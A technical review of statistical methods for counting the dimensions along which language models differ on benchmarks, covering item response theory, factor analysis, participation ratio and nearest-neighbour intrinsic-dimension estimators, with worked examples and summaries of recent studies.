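To choose the number of traits, researchers can hide some answers, fit the formula with one trait, two traits and so on, and see which version predicts the hidden answers best. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) hid a fifth of the answers that 81 models gave to 398 items from HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful behavior. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the formula gave to the hidden answers was about 63% with one trait and 75% with two, and it stayed there up to ten traits. One trait was too few, but the method could not identify which number from two to ten was best.

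Extra traits may not explain all of the improvement. When the researchers kept one trait but gave each item a minimum pass rate, the typical probability rose to 72%. A poorly shaped curve can therefore look like a missing dimension. Better evidence for several traits comes from a version with three, one each for direct requests, requests within longer texts and requests for copyrighted material. It reached 77% with fewer parameters than the improved one-trait version.

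Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out whole models instead of single answers. Adding a second trait improved the predictions a great deal. Adding a third helped less than half as much, and adding a fourth helped only slightly. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, was best with two traits.

Hardly any real test depends on exactly one trait, so psychometricians use a looser standard. A test is "essentially unidimensional" if one trait dominates and, among test takers with equal amounts of that trait, the remaining correlations between items average close to zero in a long test. Minor traits may be present as long as none affects a large share of the items. Analysts often judge whether a test meets this standard by how far the first eigenvalue exceeds the second.

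Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, calculated this ratio for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using up to 6,544 model entries from two public leaderboards. In high school psychology, the first component explained 64% of the variance and was 12.7 times as large as the second. In abstract algebra, it explained 26% and was only 1.7 times as large as the second.

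Psychology is a good candidate for essential unidimensionality, but a significance test would still reject a single factor. With 491 items, the ratio implies a second eigenvalue of about 25, while chance would produce roughly 1.6 in a table of that shape. The second dimension is real but small, so a single score would lose little. The algebra result is harder to interpret because the questions were difficult for these models, and 46 of the 100 had an estimated discrimination of zero. Many answers may have been guesses, and guessing also flattens the eigenvalue spectrum.

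### Correlations between pass/fail answers

The ordinary correlation between two pass/fail items depends on their difficulty as well as on what they measure. Suppose 100 models take two items that depend only on the same ability. Fifty pass the easier item, and the best ten of those also pass the harder one. The correlation is only 0.33, because 40 models passed one item and failed the other. If the items were equally hard, the correlation would be 1. A factor analysis of these correlations tends to put easy items in one factor and hard items in another, so it can find two dimensions even when all the items measure one ability.

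Tetrachoric correlations correct for this. The method assumes that a hidden, normally distributed quantity underlies each item, and that a model passes the item when this quantity exceeds a threshold. The item's pass rate determines the threshold. The tetrachoric correlation between two items is the correlation between their hidden quantities that best fits the number of models that passed both items, only one, or neither.

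In the example, the tetrachoric correlation is 1, as it should be. Now suppose that half the models pass each of two items, a third pass both, and a third fail both. The ordinary correlation is again 0.33, but the tetrachoric correlation is 0.5. Factor analysis of tetrachoric correlations is closely related to item response theory, since both assume a continuous trait behind each pass or fail. Analysts can convert item discriminations into factor loadings.

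The correction needs many more models than most studies have. If one of the four pass/fail combinations for a pair of items never occurs, the estimate can jump to 1 or −1. Each pair is also estimated separately, so the results can be inconsistent. For example, item A may correlate almost perfectly with B, and B with C, while A and C appear uncorrelated. The correlation matrix then has negative eigenvalues, which can't be interpreted as variances.

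Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, had this problem with 29 models and 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. Their tetrachoric grid was unusable for factor analysis, so they simulated 29 models that differed in only one ability and compared the results with the real ones. Subject area explained 3.5% of the variance in the leading components of the real data and an average of 3.1% in the simulations. The real figure would have had to exceed 4.2% to count as evidence of separate subject abilities. According to further simulations, their tests would have detected clearly distinct abilities but could have missed small differences.

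### Few models, and many of them related

Human testing often involves thousands of people and a few dozen questions, while studies of language models usually involve few models and many questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues warn that AI benchmark data often depart from the human testing conditions for which the standard methods were developed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reports that Jiang, Kwon and colleagues found estimates of item properties to be poor with 30 test takers.

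One symptom is extremely high discrimination estimates. If every strong model in a small group passes an item and every weak one fails it, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep. In Sharma and colleagues' analysis, between 14% and 26% of the items had a discrimination above 5, depending on where the calculation started, and the researchers capped them at that value. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. Adding a statistical penalty on extreme values raised this to 76%, so such a penalty seems essential with samples of this size.

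Asking the same model again may reduce random noise in its answers, but it doesn't help much because, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, it doesn't add an independent test taker. They suggest recording the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of only a pass or fail. In their simulations, which started with pass/fail results from 100 models, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 more pass/fail models. This advantage assumes that the probabilities are less noisy than single answers and measure the same thing. Many companies also don't reveal these probabilities.

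Researchers can also simulate data from their fitted formula, with the same number of models and items, and check whether the analysis recovers the values they put in. Jiang and colleagues recommend this check, and it would be a sensible minimum for any study with fewer than a few hundred models.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if the models are related. Of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' full sample, 36 come from Alibaba, and seven developers account for nearly two thirds. Two entries with different names appear to be the same model. Related models often share training data and methods, so their strengths and weaknesses are likely to coincide. Takayama and Shimizu saw this in high school government and politics. When they plotted estimated ability against average probability of a correct answer, models derived from Mistral's models formed a separate band.

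If one developer's models all do well on a set of tasks because they share training data, those tasks will correlate across the sample and can create a factor, even if they draw on unrelated abilities. Stewart and colleagues tested for developer effects by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal scores. The two groups still passed some items at different rates. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models separately on each kind of prompt, which suggests that the single score had mixed several traits. The groups had only 21 and 11 models, so a real difference between the developers remains possible.

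Kearns also questions treating language models as a sample from a population. Companies may release only models that did well in internal tests, and the set of available models changes quickly. Developers also choose each model's size, which affects nearly every score, so a factor that looks like general ability may largely reflect size.

Standard parallel analysis does not account for these relationships, because every row of its random table is independent. Maimon and colleagues' 60 models belong to 24 families. If the models within each family were identical, the table would have only 24 independent rows, and the largest eigenvalue from chance would be about 5.5 instead of 3.4. Models within a family do differ, so the right value lies between these two, and an analyst who assumes 60 independent models could mistake a chance eigenvalue of 4 for a real factor.

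## How do nearest-neighbor methods estimate dimension?

Nearest-neighbor methods estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between nearby points. A curved surface is nearly flat over short enough distances, so these methods can largely avoid counting the extra dimensions that curvature adds to linear estimates.

The number of neighbors within a radius of a point grows as the radius raised to the power of the dimension. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbors. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in a solid block it increases eightfold. A researcher who counts 10 neighbors within one unit of a point and 80 within two units can therefore estimate a dimension of three.

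### Two neighbors per point

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, reduced the calculation to two distances per point: r₁ to the nearest neighbor and r₂ to the second nearest. Their estimate depends on the ratio μ = r₂ ÷ r₁, and a short argument leads to it:

1. Draw a ball around a point, reaching out to its second neighbor. Only the first neighbor lies inside. If the density of points is roughly constant there, the first neighbor is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball.
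2. The ratio exceeds some value m when the first neighbor lies within r₂ ÷ m of the center. That smaller ball has (1/m)ᵈ of the volume, where d is the dimension, so the probability is m⁻ᵈ.
3. It follows that the natural logarithm of μ has an average of 1/d.
4. Averaging the logarithms over all N points and inverting the result gives the estimate:

d ≈ N ÷ (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μₙ)

The density cancels out because only the ratio matters. Suppose five points lie on a line at positions 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10.

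| Position | Nearest neighbor | Second neighbor | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.25 |

The logs add up to 4.37, and 5 ÷ 4.37 is 1.1, close to the true dimension of one. This is partly luck, since moving the last two points to 7 and 12 would change the estimate to 1.7. With 1,000 points, the error from chance would be about 3% if the assumptions held. Placing the same points along a diagonal line in a table with 100 columns would multiply every distance by the same amount, so the estimate would not change.

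*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this formula. Facco and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios, leaving out the largest 10% because a few outliers can dominate the fit. In a 20-dimensional test with many outliers, leaving out the largest ratios raised the estimate from 6 to 22. For a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, the estimate was 2.01 with or without them.

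### More neighbors per point

An older method, from Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, uses the distances to a point's k nearest neighbors. It chooses the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable. If Tⱼ is the distance to the jth neighbor, the estimate at one point is:

d ≈ (k − 1) ÷ (log(Tₖ/T₁) + log(Tₖ/T₂) + … + log(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁))

For neighbors at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logs add up to 2.37 and the estimate is 1.3. On a flat sheet the distances would grow more like 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, because the number of neighbors rises with the square of the radius. This halves every log, so the estimate doubles to 2.5. Both estimates are a little high. Replacing k − 1 with k − 2 removes this bias in large samples and gives 0.8 and 1.7 here.

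A single point's estimate is noisy. With 20 neighbors, its standard deviation is about a quarter of the true dimension, so Levina and Bickel average over all points and over every k from 10 to 20. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, recommend instead averaging the inverses of the estimates and inverting the result. In their tests, this greatly reduced the overestimates that small neighborhoods produce. With k = 2, this average gives exactly the two-neighbor formula.

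### The estimate changes with scale

A noisy line looks one-dimensional from a distance but has two or more dimensions close up. Levina and Bickel tested this by increasing the correlation among five variables, which narrowed the cloud of points toward a line. The estimated dimension stayed near five until the correlation was almost perfect. Then it depended on the sample size, because 100 points looked like a line while 2,000 were dense enough to fill the space around it.

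Noise varies in every recorded direction, so when neighbors are close enough for noise to dominate the distances between them, the estimate climbs toward the number of columns in the data. More data brings neighbors closer together and can therefore raise the estimate. Facco and colleagues check for this by repeating the calculation on smaller random subsets, in which neighbors are farther apart, and looking for a plateau, a range of subset sizes over which the estimate stays the same. For 50,000 points on a flat sheet with slight noise in 20 other directions, the estimate was two with subsets of around 1,000 points and rose as the subsets grew.

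The same check on 1,032 images of a handwritten "2" gave a plateau at 13.4 with 300 to 500 images and a higher value with the full set. For pictures of an artificial face that varied only in lighting and two viewing angles, the plateau was at 3.5. Levina and Bickel obtained 4.3 for the faces and consider about four reasonable, since flat pictures of a turning head may need an extra coordinate.

Another way to avoid noise is to compare more distant neighbors, such as the 20th and 40th. GRIDE, an extension of the two-neighbor method, does this. The drawback is that larger neighborhoods are more likely to bend or to reach the edge of the data.

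Researchers disagree about how much noise matters in practice. Binnie and colleagues found that a small amount of noise led to large overestimates of the dimension of a six-dimensional sphere in an 11-dimensional space. *Less is More* (2025) reports that two-neighbor estimates remained stable with noise added to the internal states of RoBERTa, an older language model, but that noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.01 and may have been small compared with the distances between neighbors. Chun and colleagues also designed a local version of their corrected participation ratio to resist noise better.

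A dimension estimate describes the source of the data, and it assumes that this source is reasonably smooth. Even without noise, a finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension. Binnie and colleagues point out that one can always draw a single curve through all the points.

### High dimensions and small samples

Halving the typical distance between neighbors takes twice as many points on a line, about 1,000 times as many in 10 dimensions, and about a million times as many in 20. In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbors are therefore usually far away, and the density is unlikely to be constant over that distance. Many points also lie near an edge, with no neighbors on one side. In a 20-dimensional ball, for example, 88% of the volume is in the outer tenth of the radius.

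These effects usually make the estimate too low. Binnie and colleagues tested 13 estimators on artificial data with up to 5,000 points, and most did well up to about six dimensions and poorly beyond that. Overestimates were common, however, on data made from rotation matrices. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, cite a proof that, for smooth and well-behaved shapes, the best possible estimator's chance of error falls exponentially as points are added. But researchers can't tell from this result how many points they need.

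Tables of models by tasks rarely have more than a few hundred rows, so nearest-neighbor methods are a poor choice for estimating between-model dimensionality unless it is very low.

### Repeated and discrete answers

The formulas assume that no two points coincide. Language models often give the same answer twice, which makes the nearest distance zero, the ratio infinite and the two-neighbor estimate zero. If three answers are identical, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Removing duplicates makes the calculation possible, but the estimate then no longer reflects how often the model gives each answer.

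Near-duplicates cause a milder version of the problem. If every model in a table had a near-duplicate ten times closer than the next-nearest model, the estimate would be 1 ÷ log 10, or 0.43, whatever the true dimension.

Scores with few possible values push the estimate up. For eight pass/fail questions, the distance between two models depends only on how many results differ, so it can take only nine values. Many first and second neighbors will therefore be equally far away, and each tie adds zero to the sum of log distance ratios, which raises the estimate. If every point has a tie, the estimate is infinite. Adding a little random noise would break the ties, but the method would then measure the dimension of the noise. Binnie and colleagues mention separate estimators for discrete spaces, which would be a better starting point for such data.

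### Activations in language models

Most applications to language models use activations, whose values have many decimal places, so two are rarely identical. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) studied 28 open-weight models. The largest has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions on grammar, news topics, sentiment, academic subjects, and cause and effect, as well as simple arithmetic and number-comparison tasks.

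For each question, the researchers recorded the activations at the last position in the prompt, just before the model produces its answer. They treated each question's activations as one point and estimated the dimension separately at every layer, or stage of processing. Their main results come from GRIDE with the 20th and 40th neighbors. The estimates ranged from about 5 to 38, while the activations typically had 768 to 4,096 coordinates.

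Dimension usually rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* also found a peak in the middle layers of all six models it examined. Joshi and colleagues converted each layer's activations directly into an answer, and on academic questions the sharpest rise in accuracy came after the peak. They treat this as a correlation and don't claim that the fall in dimension produces the model's decision.

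The absolute values are probably too low. Several of the question sets had only about 1,000 questions. For that many points from a round, bell-shaped cloud, a GRIDE estimate from the 20th and 40th neighbors would be roughly as follows:

| True dimension | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14 |
| 50 | 24 |
| 100 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 120 |

Real activations don't form a round cloud, so these figures can't be used to correct estimates, but they do suggest that a true dimension of 100 could produce an estimate of 35. It is much safer to conclude only that the activations occupy far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates.

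The estimate is also a poor indicator of ability. On one set of cause-and-effect questions with two options each, GPT-2 and an instruction-trained version of Llama 3 both had a final-layer dimension of 15.41. GPT-2 answered 49% correctly, which is no better than guessing, and Llama 3 answered 85% correctly. Among models that beat guessing, the correlation between final-layer dimension and accuracy ranged from −0.81 to 0.25 across the question sets.

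When a model answers a question with two options, its visible behavior is a choice between two letters, and a single number can record how strongly it favors one over the other. The internal activations behind that choice can still vary in 15 or more directions, so an estimate from activations doesn't measure the dimension of the model's range of behavior.

### Embedded outputs

To apply these methods to written answers, researchers first need distances between texts. They can get these from an embedding model, a separate program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Few studies have estimated the dimension of a language model's outputs this way.

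One of the closest studies, *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026), had GPT-2 write 3,000 variations of a medical text and converted each into an embedding of 768 numbers. The estimated dimension increased with temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4, it rose from 10 to 21 for a Mistral model and from 4 to 32 for a small Llama model. The method appears to rely on reconstructing the embeddings from a few straight directions, not on neighbor distances, so these estimates aren't directly comparable with Joshi and colleagues' results. They also cover only variations on one text at a time, which are a small part of what a model can write.

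*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) measures a still narrower quantity, the dimension of a single text. It treats each text of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) as a cloud of points, one per token, and the Levina–Bickel estimate is about 12. This doesn't measure how much texts differ from one another, so a model could write a thousand very different texts that each had a dimension of 12.

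When outputs are embedded, the estimate depends on the embedding model as well as the language model. If the embedding puts "7 × 8 = 56" and "7 × 8 = 54" at almost the same point, the distances barely reflect the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. An embedding can also add directions, for example by separating answers by length or layout when the researcher only wants to study honesty.

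*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns that estimates are sensitive to the choice of embedding model, and that results from different estimators can't be compared directly. Some embedding models also accept an instruction about the purpose of the embedding, and *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that changing this instruction changes the measured dimension. A researcher comparing two language models should therefore repeat the comparison with several embedding models, using the same number of answers from each language model. A difference that appears with every embedding model is much more likely to come from the language models.

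## Why do the methods disagree on the same data?

Much of the disagreement comes from how the methods treat variance unique to one measurement. Factor models exclude it, nearest-neighbor methods count all of it, and most summaries of a spectrum count part of it.

### One ability, ten tests

Suppose we give ten tests to a very large group of models, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A single ability with a loading of 0.71 on each test would explain this, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The ability then accounts for half of the variance in each test, and the other half is unique to that test. The correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 5.5 and nine of 0.5.

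| Method | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Common factor model | 1 |
| Parallel analysis, large sample | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 3.1 |
| Effective rank | 5.3 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 8 |
| Nearest neighbors, dense data | about 10 |

The factor model replaces each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with the shared variance, 0.5. The eigenvalues become one 5 and nine zeros, which leaves one factor. Parallel analysis keeps the unique variance but compares each eigenvalue with the value expected for unrelated tests, which is close to 1 in a large sample. Only the largest eigenvalue, 5.5, exceeds that value, so parallel analysis also retains one dimension.

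The largest direction holds 55% of the variance and the other nine hold 5% each. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The squares are 0.3025 for the largest direction and 0.0025 for each of the others, which add up to 0.325, so the ratio is about 3.1. The nine small directions barely affect this sum. The ratio exceeds 1 mainly because unique variance has reduced the largest share from 100% to 55%, so a value of 3.1 is not evidence of a second or third ability. The effective rank doesn't square the shares, so the small directions count for more.

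To reach its threshold, the 90% rule must keep the large direction and seven of the nine small ones. The small ones are all equal in size, so the choice of which seven to keep is arbitrary.

Nearest-neighbor methods give about 10 because the unique part of each test varies independently, so the points fill a ten-dimensional space. The cloud of points is about three times as long in one direction as in the others, but this makes little difference over the short distances that these methods measure.

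If we could remove the unique variance, every model would lie on a single line and all six methods would give 1. Whether we should remove it depends on what it is. It could be random error or ten narrow skills, each measured by only one test. Running each test twice helps to tell these apart. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) describes a standard correction, which divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities (the proportion of each test's variance that is not error). If the reliability is 0.5, all the unique variance is error, the corrected correlation is 1, and the participation ratio falls to 1. If the reliability is 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.625 and the ratio is 2.2. If the tests are perfectly reliable, the correction changes nothing, and the ten dimensions describe real differences between models.

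Real data can show equally large gaps. Del Giudice analyzed the answers of 617,180 people to a questionnaire covering 30 personality traits, six for each of five broad domains. The effective rank was 17.5, the participation ratio was 10.8, and the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue was 4.4. The sample is too large for chance correlations to explain the difference.

### Adding more tests

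The methods diverge further as researchers add tests of the same kind. The table below keeps every correlation at 0.5 and assumes unlimited data.

| Tests | Factor model | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Components for 90% | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 8 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.9 | 19 | 80 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.0 | 63 | 800 | 1,000 |

As the number of tests grows, only the factor model and the participation ratio converge to a fixed value. The largest direction's share of the variance approaches ρ, the correlation between tests. The remaining variance spreads over so many directions that the sum of their squared shares approaches zero. The sum of all the squared shares therefore approaches ρ², and the participation ratio, which is its reciprocal, approaches Mazzucato and colleagues' limit of 1/ρ². Weaker links between the tests and the ability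 raise this limit, from 4 at a correlation of 0.5 to about 11 at 0.3, even though the number of abilities stays the same.

Real correlations are rarely all equal. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* gives a more general limit, which for tests of equal variance is 1 divided by the average squared correlation. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* splits that average into the squared mean of the correlations plus their squared standard deviation. If the correlations average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 1 ÷ (0.09 + 0.04), or 7.7. An analyst who used only the average correlation would get a limit of 11, which is too high.

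### When the participation ratio is too low

The participation ratio can also be smaller than the number of traits. Suppose behavior varies along five directions, one with 80% of the variance and four with 5% each, and there is no noise. The squared shares add up to 0.65, so the participation ratio is 1/0.65, or about 1.5. The effective rank is 2.2, and the 90% rule gives 3. A nearest-neighbor method with enough data would give 5.

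The participation ratio can be higher or lower than the number of traits, though it never exceeds the rank of the table. For example, the ratio is 3.1 for one ability measured by ten imperfect tests and 1.5 for five traits of unequal strength.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, nevertheless describe the ratio as an upper bound on how many separate things a benchmark measures. Their own comparison of three methods on four benchmarks contains an exception:

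| Benchmark | Participation ratio | Parallel analysis | Eigenvalues above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 1.5 | 3 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6.2 | 3 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 7.9 | 4 | 27 |
| BigCodeBench | 28.9 | 9 | 43 |

The Berkeley benchmark tests whether models call software functions correctly. Its first component explains 81% of the variance, almost the same share as in the five-direction example. Parallel analysis finds two more components that chance doesn't explain. On the other benchmarks, the ratio is two to three times the parallel analysis count.

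*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) reports a similar result. The participation ratio of a language model's internal states was lower than the two-neighbor estimate, although a linear dimension should be at least as large as the intrinsic one. The paper does not interpret the ratio. The two results do not contradict each other, because the rule applies to the number of straight directions the data span, and the participation ratio can be well below that number when one direction dominates.

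Parallel analysis can also miss the weak directions. With only ten tests, the five-direction example has one eigenvalue of 8 and four of 0.5. Because the four smaller eigenvalues are below 1, standard parallel analysis would find one factor even with unlimited data. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls this sensitivity to large signals the "shadowing effect". *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* (Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper, 2021) describes a revised version that compares the second eigenvalue with simulated data that already contain one factor. In this example, that lowers the threshold from 1 to about 0.2, so the second direction would be counted.

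### Simulations with a known answer

The examples so far have no curvature or sampling error. Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, tested the methods with both. They drew between 3 and 40 independent signals (six in most tests) from firing rates recorded in a monkey's motor cortex and mixed them at random into 96 simulated channels. In some datasets they also passed each channel through an exponential function, which curved the surface the data lay on. Finally, they added independent noise to each channel, with 1%, 10% or 20% of the signal's power.

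| Simulated data | Linear methods | Levina–Bickel and two-neighbor methods |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, no noise | Accurate | Accurate |
| Curved, no noise | Too high, by more than 400% at worst | Accurate |
| Channels rescaled to unequal variances | Mostly lower than before | Accurate |
| Noise added | Too high | Too high |
| Many true dimensions, no noise | Accurate below 20 on flat data | Increasingly too low above 6 to 10 |

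The linear methods were the 90% rule, the participation ratio and parallel analysis, but parallel analysis was the only one of the three that Altan and colleagues used in the tests of noise and high dimension. The participation ratio did well on flat data partly because they drew all six signals from the same distribution. The signals therefore had fairly even variance, with no dominant direction like the one in the example above.

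Noise caused the largest errors. With noise at only 1% of the signal's power, the nearest-neighbor estimates for curved six-dimensional data were about 18, or 200% too high. For flat data, the researchers could remove most of the noise by rebuilding the data from its leading principal components, and the estimates were then correct even at the highest noise level. For curved data, they had to train a neural network to find what two random halves of the channels had in common, and at the highest noise level the resulting estimates were still about twice the true value.

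One recommended approach is to start with parallel analysis to get an upper limit on the dimensionality, then remove noise from the data with both principal components and a neural network. If the neural network reconstructs the data better, the data are probably curved, and a nearest-neighbor method is the better choice. Otherwise parallel analysis is enough.

Noise can make a nearest-neighbor method greatly overestimate dimension. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested the two-neighbor method on 500 points placed on spheres of one to eight dimensions in a 32-dimensional space, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 added in each direction. The estimates were 2 to 18 times too high, and a circle, which has one dimension, came out at 18.7. If the circle has a radius of 1, neighboring points are about 0.013 apart along it, while noise typically separates two points by about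 0.4, so the method was measuring almost nothing but noise. The errors exceeded a limit the researchers had set beforehand, so they drew no conclusions from any of their intrinsic dimension estimates.

Using more neighbors can help when the noise is small. On the six-dimensional sphere that Binnie and colleagues tested, the Levina–Bickel and two-neighbor methods both gave 5.9 without noise. With a noise variance of 0.01, the Levina–Bickel estimate stayed at 5.9 but the two-neighbor estimate rose to 8.6. At a variance of 1, both exceeded 10.

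### Two methods can agree and both be wrong

Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, trained small neural networks on a task in which a stimulus appears at some angle and the network must respond in the same direction. The network's state should depend on only two numbers, the time within the trial and the angle of the response, so the expected dimension is two.

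For one such network, parallel analysis and the two-neighbor method both gave 7. Parallel analysis counted the many straight directions through which the curved surface bends. The two-neighbor method picked up small-scale noise, and thinning the data lowered its estimate to 2.05. The Levina–Bickel estimate was 3.3. The participation ratio was close to 1 in some training runs because one direction, which tracked time, held most of the variance.

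The researchers' own method gave 2.35. It measures how the number of point pairs grows with distance inside many small neighborhoods, discards neighborhoods that look curved or fit poorly, and takes the most common estimate. It also did well on most of Altan and colleagues' data, estimating 20.7 dimensions for curved data with 20. For curved data with 40 dimensions, it gave only 17.2, so high-dimensional curved data remain difficult.

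### Simulated test scores

Simulated test scores more closely resemble the tables that researchers use to compare language models. Sha and Zhao generated pass/fail results for 100 models on 500 tasks that depended on between 1 and 20 abilities. The participation ratio was 1.5 to 8 times too high, with the largest errors when there were few abilities, because passing or failing is a noisy sign of ability and the noise adds many small eigenvalues. Parallel analysis came closer to the true number, but the ratio still put the datasets in nearly the right order. On the four real benchmarks above, the two methods' rankings are also closer than their estimates of the number of dimensions.

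*On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* simulated data from 200 test takers with four underlying factors. Keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 gave too many factors with principal components but tended to give too few with factor analysis. Factor analysis removes unique variance, which lowers the eigenvalues and makes the same cut-off stricter. Parallel analysis was accurate, especially with principal components.

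Cosemans and colleagues made their simulations more realistic by adding many minor influences that an analyst would not want to count. Exploratory graph analysis was the most accurate method in most conditions. For pass/fail data, ordinary correlations led to better decisions about the number of factors than tetrachoric correlations, which are designed for such data. An analyst with pass/fail scores should therefore try both and treat any factor that appears with only one as doubtful.

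### Matching the estimator to the question

| Estimator | Question it answers | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Common factor model | How many shared influences explain the correlations between measurements? | Ignores real skills that only one test measures; the count depends on the rule for acceptable fit |
| Parallel analysis | How many components are larger than chance would produce? | Misses weak factors behind a strong one; counts curvature as extra dimensions |
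| Participation ratio | How many equally strong directions would concentrate the variance to the same degree? | Noise raises it; small samples and one dominant direction lower it |
| Effective rank | How many equally strong directions would spread the variance as evenly, by Shannon entropy? | Noise raises it more than the participation ratio; small samples lower it |
| Components for 90% of the variance | How many straight directions are needed to reconstruct most of the data? | Depends on the cut-off; noise and curvature raise it |
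| Nearest-neighbor methods | How many coordinates locate a point among its close neighbors? | Small-scale noise raises them; sparse data in high dimensions lower them |

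## How many dimensions separate models on ability tests?

On ability tests, language models differ mainly along one large dimension. In recent analyses, it accounts for between half and nine tenths of the variance in scores. Researchers disagree about how many smaller dimensions are real, and they can't determine from scores alone what the large one is. It could be a single underlying ability, an effect of model size, or the result of developers improving many separate abilities at once.

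### Studies from 2023 and 2024

The early studies covered models far weaker than today's, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Burnell and colleagues used scores from HELM, a public collection of language tasks, for models released between 2020 and early 2023. The models ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The average correlation between scores on pairs of tasks was 0.56.

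They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity. It suggested three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance. Because the sample was small and the fit was poor, they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that sets the number of factors automatically. This also gave three factors, with largely the same tasks in each.

None of the three factors dominated, and the largest explained 33% of the variance. This may be partly because of the choice of tasks. Four of the 27 tasks measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, and these formed their own factor. Most later studies left out such tasks, so they could not have found this factor.

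Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for downloadable models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Their 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and reading. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests.

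The researchers expected a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it, but fitting that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, though a one-factor model didn't fit well either. Their final model had a general factor that affects all 12 tests, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and allowances for three pairs of very similar tests. The general factor explained about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

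Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may have a stronger general factor than people partly because the tests measure them more reliably. The tests often had hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired. The tests were also less varied than a full human intelligence test, with no spatial tasks, for example. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, so test length explains only some of the difference.

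In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto wanted to predict how models would do on harder tasks. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight tests. The models came from 21 families, and none had received extra training in following instructions. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%.

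They named the three components general, reasoning and programming capability. The third puts most of its weight on HumanEval, the only programming test of the eight. It may therefore reflect variation unique to that test, which a factor analysis would have excluded from the shared factors.

### Studies since 2025

Maimon and colleagues found the most factors, eight. They ran the tests themselves and averaged the results over three wordings of each prompt. When they used six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared, and when they used nine or ten, the extra ones were redundant. They take this as support for eight, but they judged each alternative by how closely it matched the eight-factor solution, so the comparison favored eight.

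*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, used a much broader collection of tests, including computer use, video understanding and advanced mathematics. The first component explained only about half of the variance, but every test had a positive weight on it.

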